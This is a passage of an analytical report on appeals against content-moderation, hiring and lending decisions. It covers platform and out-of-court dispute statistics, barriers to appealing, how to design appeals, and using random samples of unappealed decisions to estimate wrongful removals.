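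Even a small platform's reversal rate depends on which appeals it counts. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that Tumblr, which Automattic owns, approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025. Another 10% were duplicates, and excluding them raises the rate to 47%.

### Out-of-court bodies

Few users take a dispute beyond the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes involving the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided themselves. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision. That rate is weak evidence about the quality of moderation, because a platform can lose by failing to submit the disputed post.

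Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that covers six social media platforms, reports the cases platforms lose by default separately from those they lose on the merits. It asks the platform for the disputed content and, if none arrives within 30 days, may decide for the user by default. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 7,378 default decisions. Where it could review the content, it overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upheld 1,193. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those where it reviewed the content.

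| Subject of the dispute | Decided on the merits | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post left up after a report | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overall 59% depends heavily on one kind of case. About half the decisions on the merits concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It disagreed in 45% of the 77 cases where platforms had removed a post as hate speech. People and campaign groups choose which posts to contest, so these figures don't show that platforms leave up too much hate speech overall.

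Suspended users fared worst. Platforms supplied the necessary content in very few of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes. A default decision is little help to someone who wants an account back, because the platform doesn't have to follow it.

User Rights, a German dispute body, has a similar record. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Of the cases where it needed the restricted content, it had to decide 66% with information missing. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in the system's growth. Afterwards, TikTok handled the disputed content in line with the body's view in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms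 did so in about 13%. The share of people who got what they had asked for was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta.

These results also come from a self-selected group. People who pursue a dispute for two months are probably more confident of their case than those who give up after the platform's first refusal.

### The Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, to review selected appeals from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's decisions on individual posts are binding on Meta, unlike those of an out-of-court body, but its recommendations on general rules are not, as Dawn explains. The Board picks cases for their importance, so the share of Meta's decisions it overturns can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate.

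The Oversight Board's main contribution is its recommendations, which can change a rule for everyone instead of restoring a single post. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so the number of rules Meta changed would be a better measure of their effect.

According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board also publishes summary decisions for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects a post. Meta's ordinary appeals process had not corrected those decisions, even though the posts were unchanged.

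### Reconsideration in hiring and credit

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish complaint outcomes, but the rules on hiring and lending mostly cover companies' duties to individual applicants. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how many rejected applicants ask an employer or lender to reconsider, or how many succeed. Disputes with US credit agencies don't show this either, because they concern errors in a credit report rather than the lender's decision.

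Disclosure can exist without an appeal, as in Ontario. Since January 2026, employers there with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen applicants. But in *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?*, Wilson (2026) reports consultant Gleb Tsipursky's concern that the law doesn't address what happens when the software misjudges an applicant. An applicant could learn that AI screened her application without finding out that it missed her licence.

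If employers did publish figures, a reversal rate alone wouldn't show how many people got an interview after a review. Suppose the hospital rejects 800 nurses for several posts, 40 ask for a review, and recruiters reverse 10 of the rejections. The reversal rate is 25%, but if the hospital has already filled the post in four of those 10 cases, only six people get an interview. The hospital should report the reversal rate and the number of interviews, along with how many of the 800 received an explanation that mentioned the software and the right to a review.

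### Why people with a good case don't appeal

The first obstacle to appealing is not knowing that an appeal exists. Appeals Centre Europe complained in its first report, in 2025, that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", even though the law requires platforms to tell users about them. The New York State Comptroller found that job applicants often don't know that software screened them.

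People may not be told enough about a decision to argue their case. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, has filed a complaint alleging that TikTok systematically fails to give adequate reasons for its moderation decisions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process doesn't let users explain themselves or add evidence. An author whose post quoted a slur, for example, would need a chance to explain the context. Meta denies breaking the law.

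Language can make it harder to file an appeal and to have it understood. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts in most EU languages but offers its forms in only seven. Lithuanian and Slovak are not among them, yet Lithuania and Slovakia rank among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. The forms don't stop everyone, then, but the ranking doesn't measure how many others gave up. An earlier transparency report from X listed one moderator with professional Polish and 69 whose main working language was German, so a Polish author could appeal as easily as a German one and still get a worse review.

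Davy writes that willingness to appeal varies considerably between people and groups. An organisation could measure this among its own applicants by surveying a random sample of those it rejected, including people who didn't appeal. It could ask whether they understood the reason for the rejection, knew they could ask for a review and thought it worth the effort. A group that rarely appeals needs help if its members never saw the notice, but not if they trust the decision.

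### Designing an appeal that can change the result

An explanation should name something the person can check, such as a missing nursing licence. Tsipursky, a consultant who sells advice on adopting AI, would have the software explain an apparent mismatch and let the candidate respond before the rejection becomes final. This would help because the vacancy would still be open. It would work better for facts such as licences and dates than for a low "communication" score, which a candidate can't easily disprove.

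Allowing new evidence makes an appeal fairer but changes what a reversal means. If the licence was in the nurse's original file, the software made a mistake. If a borrower sends a tax return that the lender had never seen, the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. The organisation should therefore record whether each reversal came from a mistake in assessing the original file, new information, a change of policy or goodwill. Reversals of mistakes show where the software went wrong, and those based on new information may show that the form asks for the wrong documents.

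When a new reviewer handles an appeal, nobody has to admit their own mistake, but the new reviewer may have learned the same mistaken rule. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's second reviewers have the same policies, training and tools as the first. They cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft decisions for a quality review. The extra review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. A second reader from outside the team, or a native speaker of the post's dialect, would be more likely to catch errors that the first reader's colleagues also make.

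Showing reviewers the person's own explanation seems to affect whether they reverse a decision. User Rights sends the explanation to the platform at the start of a dispute, and platforms reversed their own decisions at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases, according to Eder and colleagues. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Nobody randomly assigned platforms to receive explanations, so the threat of an outside ruling may have prompted some of the reversals.

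Appeal reviewers can also judge the file before they see the original score, to limit automation bias. The organisation can test whether this helps by randomly choosing which reviewers see the score from the start.

Appeal deadlines should depend on how quickly the decision becomes irreversible. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which may be acceptable for a lost account but is too slow for a post about next week's election. A hospital that fills its vacancies in a month needs to finish reviews within days, even if the law allows much longer.

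Putting a decision on hold during an appeal is safest when the delay harms nobody else. The hospital could keep one interview slot open until the reviews end, and a lender could hold the offered interest rate. A platform that left every disputed post up would leave threats up too, so it could put a warning screen over the less dangerous posts and keep the rest down. It should save a copy of every disputed post, because reviewers can't judge an appeal without seeing the post.

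### Checking the decisions that nobody contests

A random sample of unappealed decisions shows what the appeals missed. In the simplest version:

estimated errors = errors reversed on appeal + unappealed decisions × share of the sample found wrong

Suppose the platform from the opening example removes 100,000 posts in each dialect, with the same error and appeal rates as before. It asks expert speakers of each dialect to check 300 unappealed removals.

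| | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 3,800 | 2,600 |
| Reversed on appeal | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Unappealed removals | 96,200 | 97,400 |
| Wrong in the sample of 300 | 25 | 59 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 10,000 | 20,200 |

The estimates have a margin of error of about 3,000 for the first dialect and 4,400 for the second, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the appeals alone, the difference had appeared to go in the opposite direction. Checking 600 posts at three minutes each takes 30 hours.

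The formula assumes that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. To test that, the platform should add some refused and some granted appeals to the sample, without telling the experts which cases are which. Sampling refusals is practical even for a large public agency. The US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy programme has kept records of its checks on refused unemployment claims since 2001.

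The platform can then compare the result with its acceptance criterion. If people published a million harmless posts in each dialect, the software wrongly removed about 1% of them in the first and 2% in the second. A platform that requires the upper confidence bound of the gap to stay below one percentage point would have to withdraw the software's pass. To estimate how many harmless posts people published in each dialect, the platform would need a separate sample of the posts it left up.

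X already does part of this. It has people check a sample of posts before it launches an automated rule, and it reviews the rule if the share of overturned decisions changes sharply. But the problem with the second dialect in the example could go unnoticed indefinitely, because that dialect's overturn rate was low from the start. Checking a random sample every few months would find it.

The platform can use the errors it finds to improve the next version of the software, but it shouldn't train the software on successful appeals alone, because that would mostly correct mistakes affecting people who appeal. It should also reserve some of the randomly sampled cases for the next acceptance test.

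The hospital can do the same by including both appealed and unappealed cases in the rejected applications its senior nurses read. A lender that rereads an application can find an old income figure or a misread bank statement, but it can't tell from rereading whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.
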